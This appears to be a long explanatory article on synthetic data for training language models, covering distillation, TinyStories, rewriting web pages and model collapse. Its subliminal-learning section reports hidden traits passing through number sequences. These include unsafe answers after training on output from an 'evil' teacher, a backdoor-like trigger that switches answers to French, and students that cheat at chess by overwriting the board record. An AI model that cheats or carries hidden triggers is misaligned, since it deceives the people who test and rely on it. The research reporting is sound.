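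Estimates of how many traces a student needs differ widely. *s1* (2025) collected 59,000 examples and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 of them. The open dataset OpenThoughts 3, from the same year, has over a thousand times as many examples as s1 used, and more than 60 times as many tokens as the largest set in the ChatGPT study. A set as small as s1's can work only if the base model already has most of the ability, as the elicitation view holds. s1 also controls the length of the reasoning at test time, by cutting it off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, so the model's scores reflect more than the 1,000 examples.

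Some newer methods use the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. A written answer contains one token at each position, while the probabilities also show how likely the teacher was to choose each alternative. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This corrects the kinds of mistakes the student makes, which seldom occur in a stronger model's writing. The method that worked for Gemma in the opening section used probabilities in a similar way, with a copy of the student as teacher.

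### Providers' rules

OpenAI's terms for text-davinci-003 prohibited customers from using it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Taori and colleagues cited these terms, LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the lack of adequate safety measures as reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic use.

Such rules are hard to enforce. Gudibande and colleagues gathered their broad set from conversations that users had already published, without querying ChatGPT. It is unclear how far an agreement with customers applies to someone who finds the text elsewhere. Methods for detecting or slowing imitation existed in 2023, but the researchers judged that most degraded the service too much to be practical. Providers can also withhold next-token probabilities, which leaves imitators with only the text. DeepSeek, by contrast, published its distilled models itself.

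Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation poses little threat to a company whose advantage lies in a strong base model, but that a company relying on special fine-tuning data for a widely available model is easy to copy. The reasoning results weaken the first half of this claim, because R1's advantage came largely from training after the base model was complete, and much smaller models acquired a good part of that advantage by training on R1's output.

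### What else passes to the student

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on and no reader would notice in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment.

1. Researchers give a teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls."
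2. They show the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue the sequence.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different phrasings.

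The student often names owls, although its training data contained only numbers. In one of Feng and colleagues' own experiments, a student named cats 87% of the time after training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats.

Subliminal learning is less strange when compared with SELF-ALIGN, where researchers also removed a prompt after it had influenced the model's answers. In subliminal learning, however, the output has no apparent connection to the prompt.

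Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed on when teacher and student had the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also offered a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see for a teacher altered by a little extra training. Let θ be the weights that both models start from and θ + δ the teacher's weights after that training. If δ is small, the teacher's output on an input x changes by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. Now the student, still at θ, takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights move by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ, where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

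δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ = η‖J(x)δ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, whatever x is, so imitating the teacher on number sequences pulls the student towards everything that changed in the teacher, including its preferences among animals. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change δ then has no particular meaning in the student. It also covers only small changes to the weights, so it does not explain the effect of a system prompt, which leaves them unchanged. Other researchers have proposed that such a prompt acts like a fixed shift in the model's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce.

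Later experiments show that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked mostly with Pythia, a family of small open models whose training runs differ in known ways. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students trained on a biased teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more than any control student did. Among these students, the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and the order of pretraining data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, typically by 0.8 points.

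Preferences transferred between models more readily when the teacher supplied probabilities. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to transfer a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This signal is less hidden, however, because the teacher's probabilities cover words that never occur in the text, including animal names. When the researchers left those names out of the training objective for one pair of Pythia models of different sizes, the transfer almost disappeared.

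Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the replies with a random one, drawing numbers as often as the biased teacher had used them. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another open family. Cloud and colleagues had earlier shuffled a teacher's numbers across its replies, which removed most of the effect in a larger OpenAI model and suggests that order matters there. The signal is also concentrated in a few tokens. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the five most informative tokens in a sequence from a teacher with a preference for owls account for about two thirds of the total difference between the probabilities it gives with and without that preference.

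Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition limits how many independent directions the weights can move in. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect strongest at middle ranks and absent when they trained all the weights, and concluded that LoRA was the cause. Feng and colleagues dispute this. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With the rate adjusted for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. Training all the weights on 25,800 sequences left the cat preference at only 3%, but the preference transferred strongly with 500,000 sequences. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with limited freedom, or with too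 many examples to memorise, fits the data through a simpler general change that includes the preference.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. One Qwen student named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, against 9% before training. Feng and colleagues' results do not address this finding, because they tested their students with the training prompt in place. Nief and colleagues also saw no effect in Llama 3.1. A stronger teacher signal makes transfer more reliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers shifted the teacher's internal activity directly instead of using a prompt, and passed on whole phrases.

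More data also makes the trait more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tested 16 animals as the teacher's favorite. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the intended animal rose the most in two cases, and a student of a tiger-loving teacher might prefer lions. With 40,000 examples, the intended animal came first in 14 cases. They also used a teacher instructed to be evil in its system prompt. Judges rated 11% of the student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 34% after 40,000, compared with 2% for a control student. A developer who tests a small sample of synthetic data may therefore miss a trait that appears when a student trains on the full set.

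Most of these studies concern simple preferences, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that skills can also pass on this way. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, with anything about counting or spelling removed. A student trained on the answers improved its counting score from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%. Because base models can already count letters somewhat, the researchers also tested a skill that no pretraining text could contain, predicting the output of a small, randomly generated neural network. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in that output. Those of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38%, more than the 27% from a simple linear formula. A student trained only on the words learned the right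 answer format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

Conditional behaviour can transfer too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences and the probabilities the teacher assigned to them. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess against a computer opponent it could not otherwise beat, for example by overwriting the record of the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untuned model and at most 7% for students trained on numbers from a teacher without the cheating tendency.

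## Can a model write the whole training corpus of another?

The student models in the previous section had learned English from human text before they saw any of a teacher's output. A model that starts from random weights and trains only on synthetic text must also learn its grammar, facts and reasoning from that text. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) showed that this can work if the subject matter is narrow enough.

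A model with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely stays coherent for more than a few words, even after long training on web text. Eldan and Li wanted to know whether coherent English requires a bigger model, or whether a small one could manage it if it didn't also have to learn about so many subjects. To find out, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands.

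### Forcing variety

If one simply asks a model for a simple story again and again, the stories are very repetitive, and Eldan and Li found that a high sampling temperature did not solve this. Temperature T changes the probability p(i) of each possible next token to

p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T),

so a value above 1 makes the choices more even. Suppose a story opens with "Once" 90% of the time, "One" 9% and "Sara" 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, these become about 79%, 17% and 4%, so "Once" still dominates. The same change affects every later token, including those where only one word makes sense, so a much higher temperature tends to produce errors before it produces many new plots.

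Newer models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with stories people had posted on a writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, and neither changing the temperature nor prompting with a list of things to avoid helped much.

Eldan and Li varied the prompt instead. They collected about 1,500 basic words and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each prompt required a story to use one randomly drawn word of each kind and to include a random selection of features, such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. For example, one prompt specified "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down on her decorations.

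If the vocabulary were split evenly between nouns, verbs and adjectives, the prompts could use 500 × 500 × 500 = 125 million different triples. Eldan and Li do not give the actual split, and an uneven one would allow fewer, for example 72 million with 900 nouns, 400 verbs and 200 adjectives. Each of the paper's six features can also be included or omitted, which multiplies the number of possible prompts by 2⁶ = 64. With the even split, two million stories would use less than 2% of the triples, but each word would still appear in about 4,000 prompts, so the student is trained on every word in many different settings.

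### What the small models could do

To test the trained models, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stopped mid-sentence. Each model completed every opening ten times. They asked GPT-4 to assess each completion as a pupil's work, first commenting on it and then marking it out of 10 for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The table gives average marks for some of the models. Width is the number of values a model uses to represent each token.

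| Model | Creativity | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64, 12 layers | 4.8 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| TinyStories, width 256, 8 layers | 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| TinyStories, width 768, 8 layers | 7.0 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

The model of width 256 has fewer than 10 million parameters but beat GPT-2 large on all three marks. As models grew, grammar improved first, while consistency needed more width and more layers. Even the largest models remained well below GPT-4 in creativity. In a variant of the dataset where instructions preceded each story, models with one layer followed the instructions poorly, and those with two did much better.

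The comparison of TinyStories models with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) rests on individual examples. In one story opening, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the continuation by a 28-million-parameter TinyStories model, the soup was too bitter, and Tom apologised and brought her bread and cheese. In GPT-2 XL's version, Tom scolded her and mentioned her daughter. A model with only 2.5 million parameters sent a tired girl "to bed", where GPT-2 XL wrote "outside". But after a mother refused to buy a dog, the 2.5-million-parameter model had the daughter ask for a dog again, while a 33-million-parameter model had the daughter ask her father for a cat.

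The models do not seem to recite their training data. When Eldan and Li cut off a training story about a dog that wrecks a snowman, the 2.5-million-parameter model wrote a different ending in which the children befriend the dog. They also checked that the soup opening shared no run of six words with the dataset.

These results are weak evidence about general-purpose models. The stories contain almost no history, science or programming, and the small models were tested on the same kind of text they were trained on, whereas GPT-2 had trained on text from across the web. GPT-4 helped write the stories and also graded the results, which may favour models that imitate its style. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned to write from a vast amount of human text, so the experiment shows how far a narrow part of a large model's ability can be compressed. It doesn't show whether synthetic text can replace human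 text.

### Later story collections

The random words in the TinyStories prompts varied the plots more than the phrasing. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories and "a little girl named" in 17%. The prompts did not specify how a story should begin, so many first sentences were nearly identical. They also found duplicates and some graphic violence in the dataset.

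Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the SimpleStories dataset, which contains two million stories in English and two million in Japanese. Each prompt set a topic, a theme, a style and a narrative feature. It also set the opening word's first letter and part of speech, so that stories would differ from the first token. The most common four-word phrase in the English set, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5% of stories.

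A SimpleStories model with 35 million parameters got higher scores from a GPT judge than TinyStories-33M, although the two were nearly level on grammar. The TinyStories model has 68 million parameters in total, because the figure in its name excludes those that represent the vocabulary. Better stories explain only part of the improvement. Replacing GPT-2's vocabulary with a much smaller one designed for the stories, while keeping the data and architecture the same, raised the coherence score by 27 points on a 100-point scale.

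Other researchers have used the method for languages with less available text. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) describes collections in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi built from about 300 words of each kind, which allow 27 million possible triples. In *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026), stories a model wrote directly in languages such as Tamil and Kannada had more varied wording than machine-translated stories.

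### From stories to textbooks

Eldan and Li also worked on phi, a series of small Microsoft models that extended the approach to general knowledge. Its training data combined web text with textbook-style lessons written by a large model. The idea is that a clear explanation with an example and an exercise teaches more per token than an average web page. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports that phi models with under 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times larger.

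Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested a recipe modelled on phi's under controlled conditions. They took random keywords from web pages to vary the subjects, then had Mistral-7B, an open model, write textbook chapters of about 450 tokens for different kinds of reader. The prompts asked for definitions, worked examples and often exercises. Models trained only on these chapters predicted human text much worse than models trained on unfiltered web pages. Models trained on a mixture of one third textbooks and two thirds web pages overtook those trained on web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks did worse than those trained on web pages alone.

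A stronger generator might have written better chapters. But Kang and colleagues also note that the developers of Phi-4, a later model in the series, acknowledge weak factual grounding and a risk of more false statements. The developers argue that synthetic text helps reasoning most in long training runs, when adding more web text no longer helps much.

Cosmopedia, from the company Hugging Face, is a large open collection of this kind. It contains 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mixtral wrote from prompts on a wide range of topics. DatologyAI trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens and found that a mixture of 40% Cosmopedia and 60% lightly curated web text averaged 58.6% on 14 benchmarks, against 56.6% for the web text alone. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on Cosmopedia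 alone. It scored 10.3 on their set of 12 benchmarks, well below the 13.8 for DCLM, a carefully filtered web corpus. So text of this kind can improve a mixture that contains lightly curated web pages, but it is a poor substitute for carefully filtered ones.

### Rewriting human pages

When a model writes without a source text, every fact has to come from its own parameters. A model asked for a thousand lessons on boiling eggs may mention in very few of them that eggs take longer to boil at high altitude. If the prompt contains a web page that explains this, a faithful rewrite will include it, even if the model would not have brought it up on its own.

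The source page also provides variety. Choosing one of 125 million word triples adds about 27 bits of outside information to a prompt (log₂ 125,000,000). Good language models can encode web text at roughly one bit per byte, so a page of 3,000 characters contains around 3,000 bits. Much of this is wording that the rewrite replaces, but the rest is usually far more than the 27 bits from three random words.

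In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach as Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP). They had an existing chat model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, then trained new models on the original and rewritten pages together. On C4, a noisy web corpus, this made pretraining about three times faster. They credit both the better quality of the rewritten text and its similarity in style to the tests.

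NVIDIA used the approach on a much larger scale in Nemotron-CC, rewriting two trillion tokens in several styles. Niklaus and colleagues tested these styles separately, mixing each with an equal amount of educational web text. Only varied questions and answers clearly beat DCLM, scoring 14.6 against 13.8, while Wikipedia-style rewriting scored 13.1. New formats did better, with 15.3 for turning pages into mathematical word problems with solutions and 14.8 for turning them into tables with a question.

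DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half web text and half synthetic. The average benchmark score was about 47% when the synthetic half was Cosmopedia, and about the same when it consisted of an 8-billion-parameter model's summaries of the web pages. Training on those pages twice instead gave 45.5%. Much of Cosmopedia's benefit may therefore come from packing information into fewer tokens, which does not require writing text from scratch.

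Style matters too, but less. Conversation makes up under 4% of web text. When DatologyAI raised its share to half by adding human conversations, without any synthetic text, the average score rose from 43.2% to 44.1%. BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's own mixture of rewriting styles, reached 50.4% in the earlier comparison. However, the company sells its data curation, and independent researchers have not yet confirmed the size of that lead.

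### How much synthetic text to use

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens, to measure the effect of mixing rewritten pages with web pages. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web pages alone, but a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster in long training runs. In a finer search, they estimated the best share of rewritten text at about 30%, though they tested nothing between 20% and 50%. The web pages were also unfiltered, which makes them easier to improve on.

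Later studies found very different shares.

| Study and setting | Student size | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, rewritten pages | Up to 1 billion | About 30% |
| Kang and colleagues, textbooks | Up to 1 billion | Often under 5%, rising with scale |
| Niklaus and colleagues, structured formats | 1.2 billion | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful web text | Up to 22 billion | Under 10%, rising to 32% |
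| Roberts and colleagues, 5 billion tokens of web text | 3 billion | 13%, rising to 71% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts varied human text, which favors training on human text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which ask questions about facts or a passage, and their rewritten pages often contain questions and answers. Training on the tables raised the score on one reading comprehension benchmark by 19 points over DCLM but lowered scores on tests of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resemble the test.

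Cost matters as well. Most studies treat synthetic text as free, but Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charged the rewriting to the same computing budget as the training. Let N be the student's number of parameters, M the rewriter's, D the number of training tokens and R the share of them that are rewritten. The total number of operations is then roughly

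C = 6ND + 4MRD.

The second term covers reading each source page and writing the new version. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a share of 32%, rewriting adds less than 2% to the compute needed to train a 22-billion-parameter student. For a 170-million-parameter student, it would more than triple the total. This is one reason the best share rose with the budget in their experiments.

Rewriting pages can be worth the computation even when training a small model. In an experiment in *RePro* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained partly on rewritten pages beat one that used the same total computation to train further on the best original pages.

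The best share of synthetic text also depends on how much human text is available. Repeating a page helps less each time, so new versions of it are more useful when human text is scarce. The best share may also rise with model size. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts it at about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for one with 6 billion. But 25% was the largest share tested on the bigger model, so the best share for that model may be higher.

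### Where the gain ends

Increasing the size of the rewriting model soon stops improving the training data. Niklaus and colleagues found that a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters produced much better data than one with 270 million, but a 27-billion version did no better than the 1-billion one. DatologyAI found only a small improvement from 3 to 8 billion, and Kang and colleagues found none from 8 to 70 billion. The thresholds differ with the prompts and models, but all three results fit the idea that a rewriter mainly needs to follow the source page and needs little knowledge of its own.

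Variety proved more important than following the prompt. Niklaus and colleagues compared word problems from two 1.7-billion-parameter rewriters. Every Qwen 3 output they checked had a separate problem and solution, as the prompt required, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text nevertheless performed better. In a sample of 1,000, 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same introduction, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Other differences between the rewriters may have contributed, but rigid formatting was also associated with slightly lower scores across a larger set of outputs.

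Synthetic text in a single style also adds less as training runs get longer. With 8-billion-parameter students, DatologyAI found that the advantage of Cosmopedia and of question-and-answer rewriting levelled off, while the advantage of its more varied mixture kept growing. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that gains from mathematics problems generated from web documents levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and that larger models needed fewer tokens to reach that plateau.

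It is less clear whether the benefit disappears as students grow. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a fresh one. In models with 14 to 600 million parameters, this value fell as the model size and the amount of repeated or paraphrased text increased. Roberts and colleagues report that the fitted formula predicts paraphrasing will stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

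Their own 22-billion-parameter run suggests otherwise. Training with 32% rewritten pages gave an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte on text from 16 sources, against 1.061 for web pages alone (lower is better). The model trained on this mix also beat the rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation, so a rewriter's ability does not set a hard limit on its student's.

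But about a third of the average improvement came from code. The gain was small on Wikipedia text, and performance was very slightly worse on two samples of general web text. The rewriter had trained on much more code than the student's web pages contained, and the student probably learned some of this from the rewrites. That would also explain why the best share for mathematics and code rose to 100%.

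In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues removed most of this outside knowledge. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text and gave it the same number of parameters as the student. To make it follow instructions, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 pages (about 7 million tokens) that a stronger model had rewritten. It then rewrote the original text for the student.

Student models with 3 billion parameters trained only on the original pages got worse after about three passes through them. Adding rewritten pages lowered the loss at every training budget Roberts and colleagues tested, and the best observed share of rewritten text rose from 13% at a budget equal to three passes to 71% at a budget equal to 24. The rewriter's own training data contained little beyond the original text, so most of the gain probably came from presenting the same content in new forms. Every rewrite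 started from a page written by people, and the researchers never trained another rewriter on the rewritten text.

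## Why does repeated training on unchecked output lose information?

A model that trains on a finite sample of its own output picks up some random error, usually a small amount in one round. The next model learns from data that already contain this error and adds its own. If the original data are gone, nothing corrects either error.

### Refitting a normal distribution

The effect is easy to calculate for a normal distribution, which is fully described by its mean μ and variance σ². We can fit a normal distribution to the heights of n people, draw n new heights from it, discard the old ones, fit a new distribution to the new heights, and repeat.

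The standard maximum-likelihood fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. This comes out a little too small, because the sample mean lies closer to the sampled points than the true mean does. On average, the estimate is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the distribution that produced the sample, so after t rounds

E[σ̂²(t)] = ((n − 1)/n)^t σ².

With n = 100, the average variance falls by 1% per round, so about 37% of the original remains after 100 rounds (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Extreme values become rare much faster than the variance falls. If heights average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, about one person in 5,600 is taller than 2 metres. If the variance fell to 37% of its original value and the mean stayed the same, fewer than one person in 500 million would be that tall.

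Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias. The average variance over many runs then stays at σ², but the variance in a typical run still shrinks, because each round multiplies it by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its average is 1, but one round of each multiplies the variance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. With n = 100, the median run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at σ². *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs are what matter for language models, since nobody can afford to train a long series of them many times and average the results.

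The mean also moves each round by a random step with variance σ²/n, and later steps are no more likely to bring it back than to take it further away. With the unbiased estimate, its average squared distance from the true mean grows by σ²/n per round without limit.

### How a rare word disappears

Now let the model be a table of word frequencies. Each round, it writes D words at random, and the next model's table contains the frequencies in that sample. A word with probability q is missing from the sample with probability

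(1 − q)^D ≈ e^(−qD).

A word expected to appear once per sample is missing from the first sample 37% of the time. The next table then gives it a frequency of zero, so no later model can produce it. Other runs lose the word by chance in later rounds, and after ten rounds it is gone in 84% of all runs. A word with ten expected uses per sample almost never disappears in the first round, but it is gone after ten rounds in 18% of runs. A word with a hundred expected uses is very unlikely to disappear within ten rounds.

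As with the unbiased variance, the average over many runs doesn't show the loss. The word's average frequency stays at q because the word becomes too common in some of the runs where it survives.

If the process continues long enough, only one word is left. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the expected number of rounds before this happens grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed this collapse. This is a good reason not to fear total collapse, but it offers little reassurance about rare words, which can disappear within a few rounds however large the dataset is.

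Unlike a frequency table, a real language model gives some probability even to words that never followed a given context in its training data, which should reduce the loss of information. But the model has to learn which words follow each context, and most contexts are rare, so the relevant sample is often much smaller than the whole dataset.

### Other sources of error

Both examples involve only sampling error. Shumailov and colleagues list two more sources of error in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), the paper that made the term "model collapse" widely known. One is a model too limited to represent the data. For instance, a single normal distribution fitted to the heights of toddlers and adults together predicts many people with heights between the two groups, where there are hardly any. The other is imperfect training, which may stop too early or favour some solutions over others. Larger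 samples don't remove either error.

Even when sampling error is the only error, preventing collapse requires samples that keep growing. For a normal distribution, a typical run with sample size n loses about 1/n of its variance per round, so the total loss stays limited only if the sum of these fractions does. Growing the sample in proportion to the number of rounds is not enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, cite a general proof that samples must grow faster than linearly for unbiased estimates, and faster still for biased ones. The alternative is to keep the old data in the training set. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves for normal distributions and linear regression that collapse is almost certain unless the data grow fast enough or are kept.

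### Replacing and accumulating

Early studies of model collapse mostly discarded the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each new batch of generated data to all the earlier data. They argued that accumulating data is closer to what happens on the web, where human text remains online after a new model appears.

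They proved their main result for linear regression. Each example has d input numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model trains on these labels. Beyond the noise that no model can predict, the first model has an average squared error of

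E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

When new data replace old, each model starts with its predecessor's error and adds an independent error of the same size. The k-th model therefore has an error of k × E₁, where E₁ is the first model's error.

Under accumulation, the k-th model trains on k equal batches. Because all batches share the same inputs, its weights are simply the average of the weights each batch would give alone. The first k − 1 batches average to the previous model's weights w(k−1). The new batch gives w(k−1) + e(k), where e(k) is the error from its fresh noise. The new average is therefore

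w(k) = [(k − 1) w(k−1) + w(k−1) + e(k)] / k = w(k−1) + e(k)/k.

The new noise moves the weights by only a k-th of its full effect, which adds E₁/k² to the squared error. Adding up all the rounds gives

E₁ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) < E₁ × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 E₁.

The factor π²/6, about 1.645, is Euler's value for the sum of 1/k² over all positive whole numbers. The error therefore stays below 1.65 times that of the first model no matter how many rounds follow, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

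Accumulation also means training on more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third procedure that matches this amount. In round k, it discards the old data and draws k batches from the latest model, which adds E₁/k to the error. The table gives the errors as multiples of E₁.

| Model | Replace | Replace with growing batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
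| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that T is at least d + 2. It also assumes that the model is fitted by ordinary least squares, that the batches are equal in size, and that the noise is independent and constant in size. Under these assumptions, sampling noise is the only source of error. A model that made the same systematic mistake in each round could do worse.

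The normal distribution behaves similarly. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, show that under accumulation the average variance falls by a fraction of 1/(nk²) in round k. For n = 100, more than 98% of the original variance remains after any number of rounds, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

### Experiments with language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories. These GPT-written children's stories from the previous section stood in for real data. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch on either that dataset alone or all the data so far. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

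| Model | 1st | 4th, accumulate | 4th, replace with growing batches | 4th, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | Not tested | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | Not tested | 2.23 |

By the tenth round of replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss had risen to 2.91, or to 9.85 at the lower temperature. Sampling at a low temperature favours common words, which adds a systematic bias to the random error. The larger Llama model wrote a sensible story about a crab when it trained on accumulated data, but after eight rounds of replacement it produced non-words such as "possibilitant".

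The slight improvement under accumulation does not show that the models learned anything new from the synthetic stories. The fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first, which had seen its data only once. With a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the GPT-2 model's loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but training the first model for three passes over the original stories gave a loss of 1.99.

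Generated images can also lose detail while the training loss stays stable. In an experiment with generated faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and glasses and accessories became rare. The model could still reproduce glasses when shown a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had not lost the ability to draw them.

When data accumulates, each new model takes more compute to train than the last. Kazdan and colleagues compared replacement and full accumulation with a fixed-budget procedure, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. They tested it on normal distributions, linear regression, kernel density estimation (a way of smoothing data points into a distribution), language-model pretraining and instruction tuning. In all five settings, the fixed-budget procedure produced higher loss than full accumulation but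 lower loss than replacement. Its loss usually levelled off, whereas loss under replacement kept rising. This plateau was observed over a limited number of rounds and had not been proved mathematically at the time, and the sample contains less and less real data as the pool grows. For instruction tuning, Kazdan and colleagues used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and about 12,500 examples per round. Replacement again led to collapse, and full accumulation avoided it.

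### When a little synthetic data stops progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*, showing that a training set with even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the set grows.

They also use linear regression, but with a fixed source of synthetic data. A share p of the n training examples has labels from a slightly wrong function, whose outputs differ from the true ones by an average squared amount of c². The best fit to the mixture lies a fraction p of the way from the true function to the wrong one, which gives a squared error of p²c². When n is much larger than d, the total is

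error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

More data reduce only the first term, so the error levels off at p²c² unless the synthetic share p also goes to zero. The dataset size at which this matters depends strongly on p. If σ² and c² are both 1, the two terms are equal at 4 examples per input dimension when half the data are synthetic, at 100 when a tenth are, and at 10,000 when 1% are. The claim about 1% is correct, but the error is small and would be noticeable only with a very large dataset.

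The formula also shows why synthetic data can help when real data are scarce. If d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.1, the error with 1,000 real examples is about 0.1, and adding 1,000 synthetic ones lowers it to 0.075. With 10,000 real examples the error is 0.01, and adding 10,000 synthetic ones raises it to 0.03. Kazdan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tuned Gemma 2 on mixtures of real and synthetic data. With up to 1,024 real examples, adding around a thousand synthetic ones lowered the loss, but with more real examples, adding synthetic ones nearly always raised it. However, the model that wrote the synthetic answers had already trained on the human dataset that supplied the real examples, so it may have passed on information from examples missing from the smaller mixtures.

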